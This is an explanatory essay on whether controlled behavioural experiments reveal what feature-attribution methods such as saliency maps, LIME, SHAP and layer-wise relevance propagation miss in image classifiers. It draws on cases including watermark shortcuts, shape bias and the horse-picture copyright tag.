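# Whether controlled behavioural experiments reveal what feature-attribution explanations miss

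## What feature attribution and controlled experiments are

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model does with one input. These methods score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. In a text, the parts are usually words. In an image, they are pixels or patches, and researchers draw the scores over the picture as a heat map, or saliency map. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter states a hypothesis about the model, changes one thing in the input, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs, much as psychologists do with people. Some researchers think such experiments would show things about models that attribution scores miss.

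Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and cats, and the heat map for one dog photograph is hottest over a watermark, a translucent stamp in the upper part of the picture. Does the model use the watermark? In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation by stamping the same mark on 80% of their dog photographs and 20% of their cat photographs, which made it a fairly good predictor of the label in the training data. The heat maps highlighted the mark, as they had in an earlier, much-cited case of a photographer's mark on pictures of horses.

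There are at least three possible reasons why the map highlights the watermark. The most obvious is that the model has learned a shortcut and treats the mark as a sign of "dog". The model can also make good use of a mark that carries no information about the class, because subtracting the mark where it covers the animal improves the model's predictions. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Or the map may highlight the mark because it has sharp edges, whatever the model learned. The difference matters in practice because a model that uses the shortcut should do worse once the watermarks disappear, while a model that only subtracts the mark should not.

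### How attribution methods compute their scores

We can treat a trained model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into an output, using internal numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier returns one score per class, and the user picks which score to explain, such as the one for "dog", so $f(x)$ is a single number. An attribution method returns a list $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ with one score for each feature $x_i$.

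**The gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read off: a class score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is no weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

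$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Their saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute value of this quantity across the three colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. A high value means that a very small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example where this is misleading. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

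**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to measure from a starting point. The *baseline* is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures contribution; it stands for the absence of whatever the features show. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models. Their method walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

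$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the walk and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the photograph has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, even if the model recognises the animal by its black nose.

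**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ greyed out, the score of the patch is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network classifies it as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square covers the dog's face and leaves the ball visible.

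**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It hides many parts at once. The procedure divides the input into pieces a person can recognise (words, or patches of similar pixels), switches random subsets of them off, and puts each altered input through the model. It then fits a simple model $g$, normally a weighted sum of a handful of pieces, to the results:

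$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which pieces were on, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of pieces rules out some explanations. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot express that a model calls every sepia-toned picture "retro".

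**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much each one moves the expected output when its turn comes. The movement depends on the order, so average over all orders. In the formula of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put here in terms of features,

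$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when the model "knows" only the features in $S$. Two things about $v$ cause trouble. There are $2^d$ subsets, so beyond about 20 features software has to sample. And "knows only" is ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known features. The usual software, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out, fills the gaps with values from the data regardless of what is known. When features are correlated the two definitions give different scores.

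**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works backwards through the network's own wiring. It starts with the output $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance" and hands it down one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the basic rule as

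$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and what arrives at the input features is their score. Since the denominator can come close to zero, a common variant adds a small constant to it.

### One linear model, worked through

Take a toy dog detector with three features, snout length, ear length and a watermark that is present (1) or absent (0):

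$$f = 2\cdot\text{snout} - 1\cdot\text{ears} + 3\cdot\text{watermark}$$

The photograph to explain has snout 2, ears 1 and a watermark, so the output is $4 - 1 + 3 = 6$. Suppose the training photographs average 1 for snout and 2 for ears, and half of them carry a watermark, so the watermark averages 0.5. The output at those averages is 1.5.

| Method | Baseline | Snout | Ears | Watermark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
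| Gradient | none | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | all zeros | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP | none stated; zero in effect | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | training averages | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

(LIME gets its row if it may keep all three features and nothing shrinks the coefficients. The toy model has no constant term, which spares LRP a decision about where to put it.)

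Every row is correct, but the rows differ in ways that matter to a reader. The gradient ranks the watermark as the most important feature, while every other row ranks the snout first. The ears count against "dog" relative to zero but in favour of it relative to the average photograph, because longer ears lower the model's score for "dog" and these ears are shorter than average. If the watermark is removed, its score becomes 0 with the zero baseline but −1.5 with the average one, where a missing watermark is evidence for "cat". With a linear model, though not with models in general, someone who knows the baseline can convert one row into another and calculate that removing the watermark will lower the output by exactly 3.

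### Completeness and linearity

The last column of the table holds a property that several methods satisfy by design. A method is *complete* if its scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline, either a single input or a whole distribution of them. In the toy model $6 - 0 = 6$ and $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$. The gradient's sum of 4 corresponds to nothing in particular. LRP hands out the whole output, so it is complete in this sense when the baseline output is zero.

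*Linearity*, in the version that Bilodeau and colleagues use, concerns models whose features do not interact, so that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. A linear method then gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the entire model. (Sundararajan and colleagues state it more broadly: when one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.)

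On such models, the two properties together determine the attributions. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time, and completeness requires a lone feature to receive the whole difference, so $\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$. For a weighted sum, this is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}X_j)$, the formula Lundberg and Lee give for linear models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients share their rows in the table because both have the two properties.

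The methods no longer agree once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with zeros as the baseline. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller and sets the minimum. The averaging rule behind SHAP assigns one half to each feature, because neither raises the output without the other. Both attributions are complete, since their scores sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Occlusion assigns 1 to each feature, because removing either one reduces the output to zero, so its scores sum to twice the output.

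Completeness is appealing because the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, but they don't necessarily answer a question like the one about the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, complete and linear methods cannot be relied on to beat guessing about how the output responds to a changed input.

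### The parts of a controlled experiment

An experiment on the watermark begins with the falsifiable *hypothesis* that the classifier trained on the stamped photographs relies on the mark as a sign of "dog". If it does, its answers should get worse when the mark no longer goes with dogs. The link between mark and class is the *manipulated factor*. Clark and colleagues varied it by testing every model on three sets of held-out photographs: a skewed set stamped in the same 80-to-20 proportion, a balanced set with the mark on half of all the photographs, and a clean set with no marks.

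The *control condition*, used for comparison, is the same kind of network trained on balanced or clean photographs, neither of which links the mark to cats or dogs. The *measured output* is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat; guessing gives 50%. Each figure below averages 25 runs, from five random splits of the data and five random sets of starting weights.

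| Trained on | Tested on skewed | Tested on balanced | Tested on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Clean | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Consistent with the hypothesis, the model trained on skewed photographs loses 13 points when the mark is no longer correlated with dogs, while the score of the model trained on balanced photographs hardly changes.

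A *confound* is a factor that changes together with the one under study and could explain the result instead. The bottom row of the table contains one. The model trained on clean photographs loses about 5 points on the skewed set and nearly 3 on the balanced set, although it never had the chance to learn which animal the mark goes with. A plausible reason is that a strange object in the picture lowers the score somewhat by itself. Strangeness is unlikely to explain the 13-point drop, because the model that lost those points had seen stamped and unstamped photographs of both animals in training, so nothing in the balanced set was new to it.

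The 13 points describe the model's behaviour across many photographs, so they don't show whether the mark changed the model's answer for the one dog whose heat map started the inquiry. To find out, the experimenter runs that photograph through the model with and without the mark and compares the two scores. The altered photograph is a *counterfactual input*, one that differs from a real input in a chosen respect.

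A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to rank models. If Clark and colleagues had used only the skewed test set, the model with the shortcut would have ranked first, with a score of 92.3. On the clean set alone, it would have ranked last. Neither ranking would test a hypothesis about why the models score as they do. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Its LIME scores highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The held-out messages had the same headers, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal that the classifier relied on header words.

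### Three kinds of intervention

A picture "without the mark" could be one with a grey box over the mark, the unstamped original, or a crop that leaves the mark out, and the model may react differently to each. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts such changes into three kinds. It studies game-playing agents, neural networks that see the screen of an Atari game and choose the moves. The three kinds are clearly distinct in a game because the program keeps a hidden state (where the ball is, which bricks remain) and draws the pixels from it.

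A *distortion* changes pixels but not the state of the game. Their example is adversarial noise, a faint pattern computed to change a network's output without a person noticing.

A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state, and therefore the picture, but keeps the concept that the hypothesis is about. One example is reflection across a line of symmetry. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, mirroring the wall preserves a gap in the bricks but moves it from the left side to the right.

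A *fat-hand* intervention also alters the concept, usually by accident. Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. An experimenter who does this to test one feature of the scene may also change the agent's distance from its enemies and its escape route, and then cannot tell which change the network responded to.

The same change can preserve one concept and destroy another, so the experimenter has to name the concept first. Mirroring the wall, for example, preserves "there is a gap" but destroys "the gap is on the left". The scheme also applies roughly to photographs, although they have no hidden state to consult. A grey box over the watermark is a distortion. Stamping a translucent mark in a corner, as a photographer would, preserves the dog. An opaque mark across the dog's face is fat-handed, because it also hides part of the animal. Even the faint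 stamp that Clark and colleagues used could overlap the animal in some pictures, which is one more reason they needed models trained on balanced photographs for comparison.

Like controlled experiments, attribution methods run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion and LIME grey out parts of a picture, SHAP mixes one input with pieces of others, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline uses a series of dimmed copies. Atrey and colleagues class the pixel changes behind saliency maps as mostly distortions. They note that the game's rendering process could never produce such pictures, so the network's response to them may not be well defined. Experimenters can make the same mistake by covering part of an image with a grey box. But an experimenter chooses a change to test a hypothesis and can say beforehand which result would refute it, whereas an attribution method applies the same procedure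 to every input, and whoever looks at the map forms a hypothesis afterwards.

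## The case for adding controlled experiments

Feature attribution belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the decisions of machine-learning models. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) argue that this field lacks psychology's standard practice of stating a causal hypothesis in advance and then trying to falsify it. They wrote for cognitive psychologists, whom they hoped to recruit. They propose inferring cognitive models of AI systems from behavioural experiments, an approach they call artificial cognition. They offer it as a complement to existing methods, which they describe as "powerful, intuitive, and ingenious".

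### Two black boxes

The argument starts from a similarity between neural networks and the human mind. A network's developer can print out every weight, but nobody can tell from the weights why the network called a picture a dog. Taylor and Taylor point out that some image classifiers have so many weights that a person could not read them all in 50 years. Companies also often keep the weights secret from outsiders, so researchers are left to study the network's inputs and outputs.

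Psychologists have always had to study mental processes without observing them directly. In 1868 Franciscus Donders compared how long people took to respond to any signal with how long they took when they had to tell signals apart and choose a response. He took the difference as the duration of the extra mental steps, which he could not observe. Taylor and Taylor credit this kind of inference for psychology's models of attention, memory and language, and they see no reason to limit it to people.

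They distinguish controlled experiments sharply from benchmarking. A developer who changes a network and gets a better score may credit the change, although the score could have risen for another reason. The difference between a guessed cause and a tested one matters when a bank refuses someone a loan based on a model's output. They argue that the bank should have a causal account that has survived attempts to refute it, rather than just telling the applicant that certain variables probably counted against them.

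### What a map leaves open

Taylor and Taylor object that any one saliency map is compatible with many different accounts of the model. They call gradient maps "correlative", a loose word for a calculated response to a small change, and put occlusion and LIME in a separate group. But the objection doesn't depend on that label, because the highlighted watermark on the dog photographs had at least three possible explanations, whichever method produced the map.

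Taylor and Taylor think that viewers faced with several possible explanations choose the one they expected. They ran LIME on Inception v3, an image classifier, with a photograph of a puppy "doing taxes" beside a long paper receipt. For the class "golden retriever", LIME highlighted parts of the dog. For "toilet tissue", it highlighted the receipt, which looks like toilet paper, and a large area of the puppy's head. They predict that most people would accept the receipt as the explanation and ignore the head.

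Another of their photographs shows a pug wrapped in a blanket. The classifier's best guess was "bath towel" and its fourth-best was "three-toed sloth". LIME highlighted the same area for both, so its map explains "bath towel" no better than it explains "three-toed sloth".

These are two hand-picked pictures, and Taylor and Taylor describe how they expect viewers to react without having measured it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) offers some evidence from a user study that compared people who saw saliency maps with people who did not. When explaining the classifier's behaviour, those with maps more often mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background. The study suggests that maps may prime people to neglect whatever the maps do not highlight. This differs from the failing Taylor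 and Taylor describe, because here the map shapes the viewer's expectations, but in both cases the viewer ends up with an untested explanation.

Colour is hard to identify from an attribution map because, unlike a tail, it doesn't occupy its own patch of the picture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem as a difference between "where" the important pixels are and "what" the model uses there. When the paper's bird classifier recognises a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the map most strongly highlights the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. The classifier could be using the stripe's colour, its shape or both, and the map would highlight the same pixels in each case. The maps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so they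 reveal little about how the classifier tells species apart. Similarly, when a model assigns three people to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, the maps highlight the eye region in all three faces.

An experimenter could recolour the red stripe without changing its shape, then reshape it without changing its colour, and see which change lowers the score for "Northern Flicker". Without such a test, researchers sometimes try to infer from the map alone which property matters. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compared an ordinary image classifier with one whose training data included pictures with the texture smoothed away. The second classifier's maps covered a larger area and included object outlines, which the paper interprets as a sign that this classifier attends more to overall shape. That may be right, but a classifier that relied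 on fur could also produce a wide map, because fur covers the whole animal.

Attribution researchers have their own answer to the "what" question. Achtibat and colleagues extend layer-wise relevance propagation to trace relevance through one internal channel of the network at a time, and for each channel they collect the pictures in which it contributed most. For the flicker, they found channels that they named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The sample pictures for the "red spot" channel were all red, which makes colour a good candidate. They based the names on their "subjective understanding" of the samples, so a person still has to interpret the result, and repainting the stripe would still be a useful test.

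Their method also showed that the network was using a streak of red in the bird's tail, which a planned experiment on the stripe would not have revealed. Achtibat and colleagues complain that methods which test a model with stimuli chosen in advance lose this ability to explore. The complaint also applies to Taylor and Taylor's proposal, because an experimenter can only refute hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

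### From a behaviour to its cause

Taylor and Taylor recommend a sequence of four steps, and they say openly that there is nothing peculiar to psychology about it.

The researcher first documents a behaviour and shows that it varies with something. For example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared three image classifiers with human viewers on pictures degraded in 12 ways. As the pictures got worse, the classifiers' accuracy fell faster than people's for most kinds of degradation. Training on degraded pictures made classifiers robust only to the kind of degradation they had trained on. The fact that networks usually learn from clean photographs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because if it were, training on one kind of noise should have helped with others.

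To infer a cause, the researcher then runs a controlled experiment. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues wanted to know whether a language network had learned grammar or only which words tend to occur together. They tested it on grammatical nonsense, in the style of Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", where it could not rely on familiar word combinations. The network still reliably predicted grammatical links between distant words in four languages.

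An explanation of when a behaviour happens should also cover when it stops, so the next task is to find its boundary conditions. A researcher can gradually strengthen one factor until the behaviour breaks down, or compare the behaviour in different circumstances, such as by testing the same self-driving car on the same road in sunshine and in rain.

The last step, which Taylor and Taylor call toying with the brain, is to change the machine and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, image classifiers represent horizontal and vertical edges more strongly than slanted ones, and Margaret Henderson and John Serences suspected that the training photographs were the cause. They retrained a network on rotated photographs, and its preferred orientations rotated to match. They used a network with random weights as a control, to rule out the architecture as the cause.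 Taylor and Taylor consider a successful prediction of this kind the highest level of explanation. Such experiments require access to the weights or the training process, however, and Taylor and Taylor turned to psychology partly because outsiders often have neither.

### Shape against colour

The proposal had a model in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that anticipated a field of "artificial cognitive psychology". Its hypothesis came from research on children, who tend to apply a new word for an object to other objects of the same shape, rather than to objects of the same colour, texture or size. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Ritter and colleagues asked whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have the same bias.

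They showed the network pictures in threes. One triple consisted of a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). The silver fork was the probe. The other two pictures carried made-up labels, and the network gave the probe the label of whichever picture lay closer to it in the network's final layer of features. The shape bias is the share of probes that receive the label of the object with the same shape:

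$$B_s = \frac{\text{probes labelled by shape}}{\text{all probes}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no preference, and a lower value means a preference for colour. Saliency maps would help little with this question, because a tuning fork's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

Ritter and colleagues used two sets of pictures. The first came from a laboratory that studies children and had ten triples of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds, with object size and background controlled. (The paper swaps the definitions of "shape match" and "colour match" when describing this set, evidently by mistake, since it gives them correctly for the second.) One of the researchers assembled the second set, 30 triples including the tuning forks, from an image search in about two days. An Inception network had a shape bias of 0.68 on the first set and 0.97 on the second. A second type of network, which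 took its input from Inception, scored 0.70 and 1.0, so it seems to have inherited the bias.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of the Inception network that differed only in their random starting weights. All 15 reached nearly the same accuracy. Their shape bias on the laboratory's pictures averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and showed no reliable correlation with accuracy. Ritter and colleagues call this variability large and conclude that networks with equal scores can differ in ways that matter.

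The conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. A standard deviation of 0.05 on 50 triples amounts to two or three triples. If every network had decided each triple by tossing a coin weighted 63% towards shape, the spread would have been about 0.07, larger than the 0.05 reported. The networks certainly answered some of the pictures differently, but it would take many more pictures to establish whether they differed in a general preference for shape.

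The finding that ImageNet networks follow shape over colour is firmer, because it holds in both sets and on average across the copies. Ritter and colleagues use it to warn that anyone building a fruit classifier on such a network should be careful, since colour often matters more than shape for telling fruit apart. But they tested shape only against colour. Geirhos and colleagues later tested shape against texture and found that networks tended to follow texture, a result that started a separate dispute.

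### Response curves for face recognition

Taylor and Taylor's main example for boundary conditions is *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018). Psychophysics is the study of how perception changes as the physical stimulus changes. In an eye test, for example, the letters shrink until the patient can no longer name them. Richard Webster and colleagues ran the equivalent test on five face-recognition programs. Three were deep networks (VGG-Face, FaceNet and OpenFace), one was a small three-layer network, and one, OpenBR, used visual features that engineers designed by hand.

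They started with 1,000 photographs and kept, for each program, only the faces that it matched without error. If a program already confused a face, they could not have told whether degrading the photograph caused a later mistake. They then degraded the remaining photographs in nine ways, including blur, noise and lower contrast, at 200 levels each, and recorded the share of faces that the program still matched. Plotting that share against the level of degradation gives an item-response curve, which shows where the program begins to fail and how abruptly. The procedure used about 5.5 million images.

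VGG-Face held up best overall. The hand-designed OpenBR outperformed several of the deep networks in most of the tests, although Richard Webster and colleagues had expected it to come last and it does worse than many programs on standard benchmarks. They also used computer-generated faces, whose eyes they could close in small steps without changing anything else. A blink badly disrupted matching in FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR, but not in VGG-Face or the three-layer network. Blur and noise are distortions in Atrey and colleagues' sense, while a blink changes the face itself and leaves the person's identity intact, so the blink result is better evidence of what would happen in front of a real camera.

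The comparison of FaceNet with OpenFace is the most instructive part. Both programs were meant to reproduce the same Google system. FaceNet scored 99.2% on the standard benchmark of face photographs and OpenFace 92.9%, yet FaceNet failed much earlier under most kinds of degradation. This discrepancy led Richard Webster and colleagues to look at the code and the data. They found that the programs had different architectures and used different software for aligning faces, and that FaceNet's developers had removed difficult pictures, such as partly hidden faces, from the training data. They suggest that the missing pictures are probably the main cause of FaceNet's earlier failures.

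Richard Webster and colleagues did not retrain either program to test their explanation. In Taylor and Taylor's terms, the study documents a behaviour and maps its boundaries but leaves the cause as a conjecture. It would be easy to design a test that trains FaceNet's architecture once with the difficult pictures and once without them, then compares the curves. Richard Webster and colleagues also describe their approach as an addition to other explanation methods.

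Both studies tested programs that are now eight or more years old, so their results are out of date, but the approach has continued. *Psychophysical-Score* (2022), for example, uses psychophysical tests to measure how closely models of visual recognition resemble biological vision.

### Machine behaviour and its descendants

Taylor and Taylor present artificial cognition as a branch of a larger programme, which Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Machine behaviour*. *Machine behaviour* called for researchers to study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on what they do in their surroundings. The paper adapts four questions that Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, had asked about animals. For a driverless car that overtakes aggressively, a researcher could ask what in its sensors and software triggers the overtaking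 (mechanism), how training or design produced the habit (development), who benefits from it in ways that keep it in use (function), and which earlier technology and market pressures led to it (evolution).

Experiments like Taylor and Taylor's deal mainly with mechanism and, when they involve retraining, with development. Rahwan and colleagues consider a much wider range of questions, such as whether pricing algorithms collude or news rankings polarise voters. For single machines, they distinguish between comparing one machine across several conditions and comparing several machines in the same condition. The face-recognition curves combine both designs.

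In 2025 two frameworks continued this broad programme. *AI Behavioral Science* argues that methods for assessing AI behaviour have become vital because AI is everywhere and increasingly "proprietary and opaque". It also includes research on how people and AI systems interact, and the use of AI as a research tool. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* contrasts a "model-centric" perspective, which aims to explain a model's internals, with a behavioural one, which aims to predict, evaluate and shape what AI agents do in context. Taylor and Taylor would not have divided the work this way, because they wanted behavioural experiments to explain how a system reaches its decisions.

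*CogGym* (2026), the closest work in method, aims to run cognitive science experiments on AI models at a large scale. It also argues that benchmark accuracy rarely captures systematic biases or graded judgements, which psychologists reveal by manipulating a factor that should matter under their theory. But *CogGym* mainly compares models with people, and a model could reproduce a human pattern without anyone learning why it gave a particular answer. *Position* (2026) argues, in the words of its subtitle, that "Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests".

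Within explainable AI itself, *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research* (Hsiao, 2026) counts experimental methods alongside computational ones and cites artificial cognition as an example of what psychology can contribute. *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence* (Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens) takes up Taylor and Taylor's call for a different purpose. It wants psychologists to help test whether explanations work for the people who receive them, which few developers of explanation methods do. It too says that existing methods should stay. Much of this literature consists of frameworks and calls to action, so it is better evidence of interest in behavioural experiments than of what those experiments have explained.

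### Whether methods made for minds suit machines

The most doubtful premise in Taylor and Taylor's argument is that methods psychologists developed for human minds will work on machines. They reply that they borrow only the methods, not the findings, because there is no reason to expect an AI system to behave like a person unless somebody designed it to. To use the methods, an experimenter only needs to change the input and observe the output, which is possible with any model.

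This is convincing for the basic logic of controlled experiments, which chemists and farmers also use, but less so for the methods psychologists have built on it. When psychologists test 40 students and draw conclusions about people in general, they rely on human brains being alike. Networks have no such common design, and Taylor and Taylor concede that the usual statistics, which treat differences between individuals as noise around a shared average, do not carry over. They suggest generalising over stimuli instead, by testing one network on a sample of scenes and inferring how it would treat other scenes of the same kind. The result then applies only to that network, so each new network requires a new experiment.

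Controls are also hard to choose, because a network may respond to something that no person would notice or think to hold fixed. Rahwan and colleagues warn that machines may show forms of intelligence that are "qualitatively different—even alien". Ritter and colleagues controlled object size and background, the confounds that occur to people who study children. Hsiao reports a comparison in which people recognised objects by inspecting a few telling features one after another, while a network used all the relevant features at once. An experimenter who assumes that a network also concentrates on one feature at a time could easily leave the others uncontrolled.

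Taylor and Taylor say that psychology's experimental methods will uncover mechanisms in machines "to the extent that" they have done so in people, and they cite their own work on the response times of a network that can stop its processing early. Ritter and colleagues are more cautious and note that behavioural tools often give no insight into the internal mechanism. A more modest goal is to predict behaviour without identifying the mechanism. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen the idea that a good theory must fit what we can observe, but its claims about what we cannot observe need not be literally true. On that view, a cognitive model of a network can be useful for predicting its behaviour even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the model's parts.

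In other respects, machines are much better subjects than people. In a one-hour session with ten minutes of instructions and ten seconds per trial, a person provides about 300 answers. Taylor and Taylor compare this with a group of OpenAI game-playing agents whose behaviour developed over 500 million trials. Most trained networks always give the same answer to the same input, so researchers need to repeat trials only for models with built-in randomness. They can also test each condition on an identical copy of a network, which prevents one trial from influencing the next. Real conditions are also easier to recreate, because a classifier receives the same kind of file in the laboratory as in real use.

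The greatest advantage is that researchers can train a new network on different data. Psychologists who suspect that children acquire the shape bias from the objects around them cannot raise a child in a world where shape is uninformative. Researchers can do the equivalent with a network by preparing the training pictures and paying for the computing time.

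## The case for feature attribution

Taylor and Taylor contrast explanation methods with experiments, but defenders of attribution can reply that many of their methods already are experiments. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP. All 26 remove parts of the input and record what the model does. They differ in how they remove a part, which output they record, and how they turn the results into scores.

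### Removal as a kind of experiment

Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one removes a single circumstance, leaves the others alone, and sees whether the outcome changes. Psychologists call the same reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines that one event did not happen to judge its influence. On this view, an occlusion map is many small experiments shown in one image. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to find out whether a classifier identifies the object itself or relies on its surroundings.

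Taylor and Taylor concede that methods such as occlusion and LIME have "some causal logic". They object that nobody states a hypothesis beforehand and that viewers see what they expect. Both objections concern how people use the methods, and a researcher could meet them by writing down a prediction before making the map. These methods therefore differ from experiments only in degree. But the argument doesn't extend to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which removes nothing from the input and which produced the defenders' best-known discovery.

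### The tag on the horse pictures

An attribution map can draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought to test. The standard example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.) They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a widely used benchmark with 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics on small patterns in a picture and feeds them to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at identifying horses, with average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

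The layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier was strongest over a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the photographs and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags and came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

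The map alone could not establish that the classifier depended on the tag, and Clark and colleagues later found that maps highlight watermarks whether or not a model has learned to use them. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The neural network's output hardly changed, so the edit had not spoiled the picture. When they placed a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse, but it detected one after they pasted the tag into the corner.

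These edits show that the tag changed the answer in particular pictures. To see whether the effect was general, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall, the share of horse pictures that a classifier finds, for pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the network's was about the same either way. This comparison agrees with the edits, but it is weaker evidence of cause because photographs from one website may resemble each other in other ways too.

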